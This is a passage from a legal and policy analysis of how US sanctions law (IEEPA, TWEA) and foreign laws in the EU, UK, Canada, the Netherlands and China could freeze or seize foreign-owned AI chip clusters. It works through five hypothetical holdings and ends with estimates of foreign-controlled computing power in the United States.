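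Graber reached the same result in the Al Haramain case, but limited it to an American entity inside the United States and to OFAC's original listing. She did not decide the rule for foreign entities or for owners whom the President names in an executive order. The Delaware company could use her ruling if its hall were in Oregon and OFAC, not the President, had listed it. Even then it might recover nothing, because according to WilmerHale at least one court has found a warrantless freeze harmless on the ground that the freeze was otherwise lawful.

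The owner has a much stronger claim if officials enter the building. Most freezes are notices sent to a bank, whose staff carry them out. OFAC froze Holy Land's offices, furnishings and vehicles as well as its accounts, but officials can freeze such property without touching it. They can't pull the power supplies out of 1,500 servers that way. In a 1977 tax case, *G.M. Leasing Corp. v. United States*, the Supreme Court held that agents could seize a debtor's cars from the street without a warrant, but could not enter its office without one to take more property. Agents also had warrants when they searched the offices of KindHearts and Al Haramain.

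Officials could ask the landlord to cut the power from his own switch room, without entering the tenant's space. They couldn't rely on his permission to enter that space, because a landlord generally can't consent to a search of premises that a tenant controls. An ordinary federal warrant is also poorly suited, since it covers evidence of a crime or property used in one, and the Virginia owner has committed none. The government would probably ask a judge for a civil order to enter, much as the tax authorities do when they want to seize a debtor's goods from private premises. Reading the disks would raise a separate problem, because customers have their own rights in their files.

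### Compensation

Courts have refused to treat a freeze as a taking that requires payment under the Fifth Amendment. According to Casey and colleagues, they reason that the government doesn't acquire title, that the freeze is formally temporary, and that people who do business across borders know a President may interrupt that business. In 1994, a New York judge applied this reasoning even to a freeze that had closed a company.

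The most worrying precedent for chip owners involves stock options. OFAC had sanctioned an executive named Paradissiotis over links to Libya. It wouldn't let him exercise his options to buy shares in an American company, and they expired. The courts found no taking, because his options had always been subordinate to the President's powers under IEEPA. Frozen chips would lose their value over several years instead of on a fixed date, but their owner would end up in a similar position.

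The Virginia company would answer with cases about land. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that a rule wiping out all the value of a plot is usually a taking, but added that owners of movable property, which would include GPUs, should expect that new rules might make it "economically worthless". In 2002 the Court refused to treat a 32-month building ban at Lake Tahoe as an automatic taking, partly because land recovers its value when a ban ends. That reasoning helps the chip owner, since old processors don't regain their value. A hostile owner would almost certainly still lose. A friendly owner would have a more serious claim if a category order had covered it and OFAC had kept its chips switched off for six years without accusing it of anything, though it would probably lose too.

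The owner's takings claim would be stronger if the government ordered the chips moved to a federal warehouse, because taking physical control counts for more than reducing value. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government takes property when it makes raisin growers hand over part of their crop, even if they may get a share of the sale money. Unlike the growers, the chip owner would keep title, so the government would argue that it was only storing the chips. If a court disagreed, it would probably award the rental value for the period, the usual measure for a temporary taking. At the full $210 million a year the hall could earn, before deducting running costs, the award would exceed the cost of the chips in under two years.

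When the government takes title, it must compensate friendly foreign owners but not enemies. When it upheld the low-priced sale of the German chemical patents, the Supreme Court assumed that enemies receive nothing. In *Russian Volunteer Fleet v. United States* (1931), a Russian company held contracts for two ships that a New York yard was building, and the government took them over in 1917. A lower court dismissed the company's claim because the United States didn't recognise the Soviet government. The Supreme Court reversed that decision, with Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes writing that the company was an "alien friend" entitled to just compensation under the Fifth Amendment. The company had only contract rights to unfinished ships, so a friendly foreign customer who has paid for undelivered GPU servers could make the same claim.

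A friendly owner could be better off having its chips taken than having them frozen. Compensation for a taking is normally the market value on the day of the taking, plus interest for delay, whereas an owner whose chips are frozen bears the full loss if their price falls. This gives the government a financial reason to keep renewing a freeze.

It is harder to say who counts as an enemy in an undeclared war. Suppose the President used IEEPA's confiscation clause against the Emirati firm that had helped the Chinese navy. The firm would argue that its country was at peace with the United States, while the government would argue that helping the Chinese navy made the firm an enemy, and might add that courts can't review that judgment. In 2004 the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals in compensation cases, refused to consider a claim for a Sudanese medicine factory that American missiles had destroyed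 in 1998, because the President had decided that it was enemy property. A judge might treat a confiscation inside the United States differently because it involves no military strike.

Claims for large sums go to the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but can't order the chips back. Foreigners can generally sue there only if their own country lets Americans sue it.

### State-owned chips and investment treaties

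A foreign government can't rely on sovereign immunity to prevent a freeze of its chips, because the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 limits what American courts can do with a foreign state's property, not the President's power to freeze it. Even in court, property that a state uses for business has less protection, and that includes GPUs it rents out. Servers inside an embassy are an exception, because the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations protects embassy buildings and their contents.

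A government can also bring a claim under international law. Iran did so at the International Court of Justice over American laws that let victims of terrorism collect from Iranian companies' frozen assets. In March 2023 the court ruled that the United States had violated a 1955 treaty by ignoring the companies' separate legal status, and it left the amount of damages to be decided later (Casey et al.). It also ruled that it couldn't hear the claim about Iran's central bank. The United States had already withdrawn from the treaty.

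Some treaties let foreign investors seek money from an arbitration panel instead of an American court. The United States has no such treaty in force with China or Russia. Its trade agreement with South Korea allows these claims, but if the US government invokes the agreement's security exception, the panel must find that the exception applies. The Virginia hall's parent could try to hold its shares through a subsidiary in a country with a better treaty, though American treaties generally let the US government refuse protection to a shell company with foreign owners. As of 2025, no foreign investor had won such a case against the United States.

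### Strength of each claim

The ratings assume that the owner is the Virginia hall's Delaware company or its parent, except where the table names someone else.

| Claim | Freeze | Ordered relocation | Vesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The statute doesn't allow it | Weak, because a plausible purpose is enough; better for a company with only passive foreign shareholders | Moderate, because no court has applied "direct and compel" to an unwilling owner's machines | Strong if there are no hostilities or declared war; weak against a finding that the owner helped the enemy |
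| The evidence is too thin | Weak, unless the file shows little beyond nationality | Weak, for the same reason | Weak under IEEPA; much stronger in a section 9 suit under TWEA, where the judge decides who owned the property |
| No notice or reasons | Strong after the first weeks, but it rarely lifts the freeze | Strong, because frozen chips can't lawfully be moved first | Moderate under IEEPA; weak under TWEA, because *Stoehr* allows seizure before a hearing |
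| Unreasonable seizure | Moderate in the western states, weak in Washington, untested in Virginia | Strong if officials enter without a court order | Strong against the entry, weak against the transfer of title |
| Compensation | Weak, even after a near-total loss of value | Moderate if federal guards control the chips | Strong for friendly foreigners; none for enemies |
| Immunity or a treaty | Weak, except for servers in an embassy | Weak, with the same exception | Weak for a Chinese parent; possible for investors with a treaty, but only for money |

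## Other governments' powers and counter-measures

OFAC can freeze chips abroad only if a US person holds them, so a foreign company's own servers in Frankfurt or Malaysia keep running unless the government there acts. Some governments won't act, and Malaysia, for example, has said it recognises only United Nations sanctions, which China and Russia can veto in the Security Council. Governments that do act use their own statutes, which differ from IEEPA on whether the owner may keep using the machines and whether the state can take them.

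### Whether a frozen cluster in Europe may keep computing

The European Union freezes the property of people and companies that all 27 member governments agree to list. Its main freeze over the war in Ukraine rests on *Council Regulation (EU) No 269/2014* (2014). EU freezes cover "economic resources", meaning any asset that isn't money but can be used to obtain funds, goods or services, which plainly includes GPUs.

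The EU ban on using frozen economic resources is narrower than the American one. An IEEPA order can forbid "use" outright, whereas the standard EU definition of a freeze, which Eurlexa reproduces from a parallel regulation, covers only using economic resources "to obtain funds, goods or services". The Council of the EU (2024) explains in its guidance that a sanctioned person may live in his own house and drive his own car, but needs authorisation to rent out the house or run the car as a taxi.

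Renting out frozen GPUs is clearly like using a frozen car as a taxi. A company that trains a model for its own staff is harder to classify, since nobody pays it or delivers anything to it. The company would argue that this is like driving its own car. But the Council made the exception for personal consumption, and a trained model is a business asset that can earn money for years. The European Commission's *Intellectual property rights* (2023) is stricter, and tells EU businesses to prevent any "access to, use of or other dealings with" frozen property. A national authority would therefore probably require authorisation for any serious training run. Neither text binds a judge, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the regulation means, as DLA Piper's *Changes to the EU Sanctions Best Practices* (2024) points out.

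Britain kept the EU's definition of economic resources after Brexit, but its Russia regulations ban only exchanging them, or using them in exchange, for funds, goods or services. Under that wording, a sanctioned company could probably keep training its own models in a British data hall.

| What the owner does with the frozen cluster | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Rents it to customers | Needs authorisation | Needs a licence |
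| Trains a model to sell | Needs authorisation | May probably train it; needs a licence to sell it |
| Trains a model for its own staff | Disputed, but probably needs authorisation | Probably needs no licence |

British ministers can detain a ship or aircraft even if its owner isn't on the sanctions list, but they have no equivalent power over servers. In March 2022 they detained the yacht *Phi* in London, although its Russian owner wasn't on the list, and the UK Supreme Court upheld the detention in July 2025.

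Even if the owner is allowed to use the chips, it may struggle to run them. The European Commission's *Asset freeze and prohibition to make funds and economic resources available* (2023) treats an employee's work as a benefit to the sanctioned owner if it helps the owner obtain funds, goods or services. The owner's bank accounts are also frozen, so a national authority would have to authorise any payment from them. Running 12,000 H100s for a year would cost about €7.4 million in electricity at €0.10 per kilowatt-hour, before cooling. The Council exempts "domestic" supplies of electricity, but a data hall is unlikely to qualify. An authority could therefore stop the computing by refusing to release the money. The owner would cite another Commission passage, which tells holders of frozen assets to avoid disproportionate harm to their owners. That argument is stronger for chips than for a bank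 deposit because chips lose value every month.

An owner who sold down to a 49 percent stake to escape OFAC's 50 Percent Rule would find the EU freeze harder to escape, because it also covers companies that a listed person controls, for example by appointing most of the board.

An EU freeze doesn't transfer title. When Italy froze the Russian businessman Andrey Melnichenko's *Sailing Yacht A* in Trieste in March 2022, its state property agency took over the upkeep, but he remained the owner. Confiscation is possible only under national law, and the Council mentions it as a penalty for breaking sanctions. An owner who secretly ran frozen chips could therefore lose them in a member state that has this penalty. EU governments have been cautious about going beyond freezing property in general. The Kyiv Independent's *A million-dollar parking fee* describes how they retreated from a plan to use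 frozen Russian reserves as collateral for a loan.

### Canada's power to take property without a war

Canada amended its Special Economic Measures Act in June 2022 so that the government could permanently take a sanctioned owner's property. The cabinet first orders the seizure, and the foreign minister can then ask a court in the province where the property is located to transfer title. The judge must order the transfer if the property is the one described in the seizure order and the person named there owns it or controls it, even indirectly. McCarthy Tétrault's *Lift Off! Canada Initiates Expropriation of Russian Aircraft* (2025) notes that the government needn't connect the property to any sanctions violation. It also needn't show that Canada is at war. If the Virginia hall were in Ontario and Canada had sanctioned the foreign parent, the parent's indirect control would be enough for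 Canada to take the servers themselves. The American REPO Act, by contrast, covers only Russian state property.

Canada's cabinet needs grounds for a seizure, such as a grave breach of international peace, gross human rights violations or serious corruption. Training a dangerous model would not meet any of these. But the cabinet can also act when an international organisation that Canada belongs to calls for economic measures against a state, so a call from a treaty body like the one in MIRI's draft might supply the grounds.

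The main test of Canada's seizure law concerns an Antonov An-124 cargo aircraft operated by the Russian carrier Volga-Dnepr Airlines. It landed in Toronto in February 2022 with a delivery of COVID-19 tests and was still unloading when Canada closed its airspace to Russian carriers. The government seized it in June 2023. Under the current order, the *Order Respecting the Seizure of Property Situated in Canada (Aircraft RA-82078)* (Canada Gazette, 2025), the Minister of Public Works takes "possession and control" of the aircraft and can manage it. Applied to a data hall, that wording would mean officials could unplug the servers and move them without the owner's consent, which IEEPA leaves as an open question.

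In February 2025 the Canadian government had to replace its first seizure order because that order named only Volga-Dnepr Airlines and Volga-Dnepr Group. The new order added Irish and Dutch companies, the Russian state-controlled bank Sberbank, and Volga-Dnepr's founder, Aleksey Isaykin. A month later the government applied to an Ontario court for forfeiture.

That court still hadn't ruled by August 2026 (de Vries, *Canada’s Federal Court Keeps a Seized Russian Antonov An-124 Grounded* (2026)). In a separate case that month, a Federal Court judge refused to take the airline and Isaykin off the sanctions list. The airline had argued that it hadn't carried military cargo since 2018 (paNOW, *Canadian judge denies Russian cargo airline sanctions relief* (2026)). The airline and Isaykin appealed at the end of September. Torontovka, a Russian-language news site in Toronto, estimated that parking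 fees might by then exceed $4 million and described the forfeiture as stalled in litigation.

Volga-Dnepr is also seeking the return of the aircraft, or at least US$100 million, through arbitration under an investment treaty that Canada signed with the Soviet Union in 1989. Global Affairs Canada's *Volga-Dnepr Airlines LLC v. Canada* lists the case as active.

It is unclear whether the Antonov can still fly after several winters outdoors. An AI chip cluster seized on the same day would have lost about 58 percent of its value by now on the six-year depreciation schedule, and the government still wouldn't own it.

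### The Dutch order over Nexperia

The Netherlands has controlled a Chinese-owned technology company without freezing or taking any of its property. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by China's Wingtech Technology, makes simple chips that car makers use in huge numbers. On 30 September 2025 the economics minister issued the first order under the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law for keeping essential goods available in an emergency. The order was meant to last a year. While it was in force, Nexperia needed approval to relocate operations, dismiss executives or make major strategic decisions, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia CEO suspended after Dutch intervention* (2025). The minister was concerned that the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was moving technology and production assets to a foreign company.

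The Enterprise Chamber, the Amsterdam court that handles company disputes, then went further. After Nexperia's other directors asked it for an inquiry, the court suspended Zhang, appointed a temporary director with decisive authority and moved all but one of the company's shares to a trustee. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) says the court acted independently of the order.

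China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, and car makers around the world ran short of chips. On 19 November 2025, after talks with Beijing, the minister suspended the order, which had lasted seven weeks. Loyens & Loeff's *Government intervention* notes that Nexperia still has to report transfers of production resources and knowledge between its sites. The court's measures stayed in place, so Wingtech didn't get control back.

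In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a formal investigation and kept its earlier measures in force. On 1 September the Chinese news service Yicai reported that a court in Dongguan had frozen 2.1 billion yuan (about $300 million) of assets in China at Wingtech's request (Yicai Global's *Wingtech Secures Freeze on Dutch Chipmaker Nexperia’s China Assets Amid Control Battle* (2026)). In November Nexperia sued Wingtech and Zhang for damages it puts at $2 billion. The Enterprise Chamber then ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its claims in China, with penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech says it will appeal and that the ruling has no effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). By mid-November Wingtech's shares had fallen more than 70 percent this year, and the court-appointed officials were preparing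 to ask investors about buying a stake in Nexperia.

An order like this could stop the foreign parent of a Dutch data hall from shipping its servers abroad or firing the local managers. It would be poorly suited to switching the servers off, because the law exists to keep goods available. A court-appointed director could have them switched off, but company courts are supposed to protect the business, and shutting down a profitable data hall would harm it.

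### China's order to disregard US sanctions

China responds to foreign sanctions mainly with rules on whether companies may comply with them. On 2 May 2026 its commerce ministry used its 2021 blocking rules for the first time, ordering companies not to recognise, enforce or comply with US sanctions on five oil refiners that Washington accused of buying Iranian crude. The order also binds foreign companies' Chinese subsidiaries and foreigners in China, according to Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026).

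A bank or insurer with operations in China could face Chinese penalties for freezing assets that OFAC tells it to freeze, according to Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China’s Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026). The blocking rules don't specify the size of the fines. According to CTILS's *Ministry of Commerce Issues Blocking Order Against U.S. SDN Sanctions*, a foreign company that refuses normal trade with the refiners might also break China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021. In April China issued further regulations that allow fines, limits on data transfers, and limits on people's entry and exit.

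If the Virginia hall's parent were Chinese, a similar order for it wouldn't unfreeze the chips, because the landlord who supplies the power is in Virginia. The order would matter more to the administrators. If they worked in Shanghai, Chinese law would forbid them to obey OFAC, so Washington couldn't expect an orderly shutdown. An American server maker's Chinese subsidiary would be less exposed than it might seem, since most OFAC programmes don't bind foreign subsidiaries, but its American parent and any American employees would directly face conflicting US and Chinese laws.

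China may enforce its counter-sanctions rules less strictly than their wording suggests. Companies can apply for exemptions if they show exceptional hardship, and banks can settle payments in yuan, which is harder for US authorities to see (Fortune (2026)). China previously let companies comply quietly with US sanctions to protect its economy, according to Bloomberg Government's *China’s Rare Defiance of US Sanctions Sparks Showdown Over Banks* (2026). Caixin Global's *Five Things to Know About China's Expanding Sanctions Shield* (2026) also predicts caution in key sectors.

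### What retaliation would cost American owners

When Trump threatened in July to spend frozen Iranian money, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, replied on X, "Once governments normalize confiscation, no one’s assets are safe" (Hürriyet Daily News' *Tehran slams Trump’s threat to use frozen Iranian assets for ships*). Iran itself, however, has little American property to take.

American companies have few frontier AI clusters to lose in the countries most likely to retaliate, because US export controls have kept the best processors out of Iran and Russia and restricted them in China. They have more to lose in friendly countries, whose governments would have little reason to retaliate unless an American order also froze their own companies' servers, as a category order covering every foreign-owned AI cluster would.

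In the worst case, losses can be large. After Western sanctions in 2022, foreign leasing companies couldn't recover about 400 aircraft from Russia. They later won €4.2 billion from insurers in a London court, according to Travel Extra's *Aviation lessors appeal US court decision blocking Russian repayments*. Ordinary property insurance usually excludes confiscation, so the owner of a data hall would need separate political-risk cover to recover anything.

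Sceptics can point to several warnings of retaliation that came to little. The Kremlin threatened "serious repercussions" over the Antonov, but the most visible response has been the airline's litigation. Bush's confiscation of $1.9 billion of Iraqi money in 2003 did not set off a wave of seizures of American property, although Iraq's government fell within weeks and couldn't retaliate.

The Nexperia case is the best evidence that retaliation can work, because China got the Dutch order suspended in seven weeks. Car makers depended on chips from Nexperia's Chinese operations, so China didn't need to seize anything Dutch. China has similar leverage over AI hardware, because it refines most of the world's rare earths, which chip-making equipment needs. Fear of retaliation can also deter Washington from acting. Del Valle reported in August that the United States had stopped short of targeting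 the big Chinese banks that finance Iran's oil trade, and that moving against Chinese firms risked worsening relations before a planned meeting between Trump and Xi. An official weighing a freeze on a Chinese-owned data hall would probably worry more about the supplies China could withhold than about American servers abroad.

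## Five ownership cases worked through

The five holdings in this section are hypothetical and together contain 84,000 accelerators. All the accelerators are H100s, to keep the sums simple, and would cost about $2.6 billion at the Virginia hall's price.

In each case the President has declared an emergency that fits the threat, and OFAC has designated the foreign party. A chip counts as frozen only if the order bars everyone from running it. It doesn't count if the order ends a customer's contract but leaves the owner free to rent the chip to someone else.

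### The five holdings

A Chinese company's US subsidiary owns 4,000 accelerators in Virginia. The parent has an interest in the chips because it controls the subsidiary and decides what they compute. Once OFAC designates the parent, the 50 Percent Rule freezes the subsidiary and its servers the same day, and the landlord has to cut off their power, about 5.6 megawatts including cooling and other equipment. All computing on the chips stops, including work for American customers. If the parent had helped China in undeclared hostilities, the Treasury could take its shares in the subsidiary and appoint directors who would keep the machines off. In a declared war, the Treasury could take the shares, and probably the servers, without showing that the parent had helped China.

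The largest holding is a US site with 50,000 accelerators. A Gulf state's investment fund owns 30 percent of the company that runs it, and American investors own the rest. If OFAC sanctions the fund, its shares, which represent about $470 million of the chips' value, are frozen, and its dividends go into a blocked account. The site can keep operating because 30 percent is below the threshold in OFAC's 50 Percent Rule.

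To stop those chips, OFAC would have to name the site's company as well, then persuade a judge that a minority shareholder has an interest in the servers. That would be hard, because this fund has neither a veto over the company's decisions nor a contract for computing time. OFAC would also struggle to say what threat a friendly Gulf state posed. If the two countries were fighting, the threat would be clear, but the fund's interest in the servers would be no larger. Under the confiscation clause, the Treasury could take only the fund's shares, and 30 percent of the votes isn't enough to order a shutdown.

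A declared war on the Gulf state would change the result. If the President defined foreign nationals under TWEA as broadly as Roosevelt did, to include companies with a substantial foreign shareholding, he could freeze or take all 50,000 chips. The American investors could then sue for their 70 percent. If they won, the government would be left with the value of about 15,000 chips.

A US cloud company owns the next 8,000 accelerators, which are also in the United States, and rents them to a Chinese laboratory. The laboratory has a right to computing time but no interest in any particular machine. If OFAC names the laboratory, the cloud company must cut it off, which ends its training runs. The cloud company would probably find another tenant quickly, because at $2 per chip-hour it would lose $384,000 in rent for every day the chips sat idle. A declared war on China would end the contract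 even if OFAC had done nothing, and the government could take any credit the laboratory had prepaid. But the chips belong to an American company, so neither statute lets the President take them.

The 20,000 accelerators in Malaysia belong to a US company, and Chinese companies rent most of them. If the owner runs the site through a branch, it has to drop any customer that OFAC names, but a Malaysian subsidiary usually wouldn't have to. In both arrangements the chips lack a foreign interest, so they keep running for other customers, in war as in peace. (If the United States fought Malaysia instead of China, the Malaysian government would be far better placed than Washington to take them.)

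In the final case, a foreign buyer has paid in full for 2,000 accelerators that are still in the manufacturer's warehouse in Texas. The payment gives the buyer an interest in the accelerators, as Iraq's deposit gave it an interest in the furnaces, so sanctioning the buyer freezes them. Because they aren't running yet, the freeze stops their delivery without interrupting any computing.

That freeze may not last. Under the rule OFAC used for Iraqi goods, a manufacturer that still had title could free the servers by putting the buyer's $62.5 million into a frozen account, and then sell them to someone else. It would probably act quickly, while it could still get a good price for the chips.

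The buyer's full payment also matters if the government wants to take the servers. If the buyer had helped its own state in the hostilities, IEEPA's confiscation clause would let the President take the buyer's contract claim. The government could then ask for delivery without owing the seller anything more.

### The results in peace, hostilities and war

The table covers peace, undeclared hostilities and declared war between the United States and the foreign party's own state. For undeclared hostilities, it assumes that the Chinese parent and the foreign buyer both helped their side, for instance by supplying its armed forces.

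| Hypothetical holding | Peace | Undeclared hostilities | Declared war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 in Virginia, Chinese parent | Chips frozen | Chips frozen, or vested through the parent's shares | Chips frozen or vested |
| 50,000 at a US site, 30 percent Gulf fund | Fund's shares frozen; chips run | Fund's shares frozen or vested; chips run | Chips frozen or vested; American investors can reclaim their part |
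| 8,000 in the US, rented to a Chinese laboratory | Contract stops; chips run | Contract stops; chips run | Contract stops; chips run |
| 20,000 in Malaysia, US owner | Contracts stop if a US person runs the site; chips run | Same as in peace | Same as in peace |
| 2,000 in a US warehouse, foreign buyer | Chips frozen | Chips frozen, or vested through the buyer's claim | Chips frozen or vested |
| **Chips the government could freeze** | **6,000** | **6,000** | **56,000** |
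| **Chips the government could vest** | **0** | **6,000** | **56,000** |

The two totals cover the same chips, so they can't be added together. In peacetime, a freeze covers 7 percent of the 84,000 chips but shuts down less than 5 percent, because the warehouse servers were never on. It shuts down only the 4,000 in Virginia.

During undeclared hostilities, the government can also take chips, but only those it could already freeze. If neither the Chinese parent nor the buyer had helped in the hostilities, the government could take none of the chips.

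### Which assumption matters most

The Gulf fund's stake affects the total far more than anything else. If the fund had a veto, or if a court accepted that any shareholding is an interest in a company's servers, the peacetime total would rise from 6,000 chips to 56,000, an increase larger than the other four holdings combined.

The table assumes that customers under the Malaysian contracts buy computing time, which the owner can supply from any machine. If they had reserved particular machines for years, the government could argue that they were close to being tenants and so had an interest in the chips. The peacetime total would then be 26,000. Such reservations are plausible, because according to Carnegie Endowment (2026), Chinese customers have reserved much of the new computing capacity in Southeast Asia on contracts of five to seven years. The same change for the laboratory's 8,000 chips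 alone would bring the total to 14,000.

If the government won all three arguments, it could freeze all 84,000 accelerators. If it lost all three, and the Chinese parent had also sold its stake down to 49 percent before OFAC acted, only the 2,000 in the warehouse would be frozen automatically. OFAC could still name the Virginia company separately, but that would take time.

In a declared war, the government's position depends less on these arguments because the President can write the definitions. But the 56,000 figure requires a war with the Gulf state. A declared war on China alone would let the government take the 4,000 chips in Virginia, plus the 2,000 in the warehouse if the buyer was Chinese.

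### Who owns AI chips in the United States

These examples overrepresent foreign-linked owners, who hold a much smaller share of real AI hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power, not counting smuggled chips. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

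These are worldwide figures, and Epoch AI's ownership data doesn't record which country the chips are in. A separate Epoch AI count put about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance in the United States in May 2025. Combining the two gives a rough estimate of the foreign-owned share:

1. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Three-quarters of that is 15 million in the United States.
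2. Without the five big American companies and the Chinese ones, about 24 percent of the world total remains, or 4.8 million. If three-quarters of this is also in the United States, that makes 3.6 million.
3. Most of the 3.6 million belongs to American companies such as CoreWeave and to the national laboratories. Some belongs to foreign companies that rent out GPUs, such as Nebius, based in Amsterdam, and Nscale, based in London.
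4. If foreign-controlled companies own between 5 and 30 percent of the 3.6 million, they hold between 180,000 and 1.1 million H100-equivalents. That is 1 to 7 percent of the AI computing power in the United States.

A middle guess is 3 percent, or about 450,000 H100-equivalents. The weakest part of the estimate is the range in step 4, which is a judgment because nobody seems to have published a count. Epoch AI also assigns owners informally. Some of the hardware it credits to an American technology company may partly belong to outside investors or serve as loan collateral, and some of those investors and lenders are presumably foreign.

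On this estimate, the two statutes leave about 14.5 million H100-equivalents in the United States untouched, or 93 to 99 percent of the total. They also mostly don't reach the American companies' data centres abroad, for the same reason they don't reach the 20,000 chips in Malaysia.

The estimate counts only owners that foreigners control. As with the hypothetical Gulf fund, the total would be far larger if a minority stake were enough. Varghese (2026), in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*, reports that MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm co-founded by the state-owned investor Mubadala, has invested in SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic. The OpenAI and Anthropic stakes would add few chips, since both companies rent nearly all their computing power. But if any shareholding counted, the freezing power would cover SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest AI data centre that Epoch AI tracks.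 Its computing power equals 1.475 million H100s, more than 17 times that of the five hypothetical holdings combined.

### How the real holdings compare

A freeze works best in the first hypothetical case, a Chinese-owned cluster on American soil, but this case is probably the rarest in practice. Epoch AI thinks most chips owned by Chinese companies are in China. Chinese companies do have some equipment in American data centres. Scott (2026), in *Banned Chinese Telecoms Still Hold Data Center Footholds, Prompting $1M-A-Day Penalty Bill*, points out that revoking a telecom company's licence doesn't remove its hardware. But the article is about telecom operators and is not evidence of large AI clusters.

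Chinese companies' rentals are much bigger. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies can use about 1 million H100-equivalents abroad (range 600,000 to 1.8 million), with the largest share in Southeast Asia. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a much wider range of 670,000 to 9 million, but thinks the true figure is probably near the bottom. Her upper figure is everything on the market that American AI labs don't use. If the lower estimates are right, Chinese companies rent roughly as much computing power as they own.

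The biggest uncertainty in ChinaTalk's estimate is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for ByteDance, TikTok's owner. The cluster closely resembles the hypothetical Malaysian site. If OFAC designated ByteDance, Oracle would have to stop serving it from any site Oracle itself ran, and could then offer the machines to someone else. OFAC would have less power over Tencent, another Chinese technology company. Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider for 15,000 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The Japanese company isn't a US person, so a designation wouldn't oblige it to cut Tencent off, though it might do so anyway to keep its access to American banks.

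Gulf and Japanese investors have put much of their money into buildings and power supply. In July 2026 MGX and two partners, both with ties to the American asset manager BlackRock, finished buying Aligned, a data-centre developer with 51 campuses in the United States and Latin America. The deal valued Aligned at about $40 billion, according to Aligned Data Centers (2026). The law firm Milbank (2026) says it advised an investment arm of Kuwait's sovereign wealth fund, which was also involved in the purchase. The announcement doesn't break down the partners' shares, so it is hard to tell how close Gulf states come to owning half.

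Japan's SoftBank agreed in December 2025 to buy DigitalBridge, an American investment firm, for $4 billion (SiliconANGLE, *SoftBank to acquire AI infrastructure investor DigitalBridge for $4B*, 2025). DigitalBridge's holdings include Vantage, which is helping to build AI campuses in Wisconsin and Texas. SoftBank says it has also broken ground on its own data centre in Lordstown, Ohio.

A landlord usually has no interest in its tenants' servers, so these investments add little to the 3 percent. But freezing a foreign landlord's property could still shut down American-owned chips, because the building would be blocked and the tenants would need a licence to keep using it and paying rent. In January, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had leased a 1.2-gigawatt data centre from SB Energy, a SoftBank company. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, that is enough power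 for roughly 850,000 H100s, ten times as many as in the five hypothetical holdings. OFAC would almost certainly license the tenants to stay, because few Presidents would want to shut down OpenAI to punish its landlord. A President who did want to stop the computing could refuse the licence, though a court might well see that as an attempt to control American property that IEEPA doesn't cover.

SoftBank also plans to rent out computing power itself, through SB Neo, a Delaware company that two SoftBank companies would own outright. SoftBank (2026) described it as a cloud business for large American customers. It is due to start service in the fiscal year that ends in March 2028 and to expand later to 10 gigawatts. That is enough for about 7 million H100s, or nearly half of the computing power estimated to be in the United States at the end of 2025. If SB Neo owns its chips and approaches that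 size, the foreign-controlled share will be far above 3 percent. The legal interest would be as clear as in the Virginia hall, but a President would have to explain how a Japanese cloud company threatened the United States.
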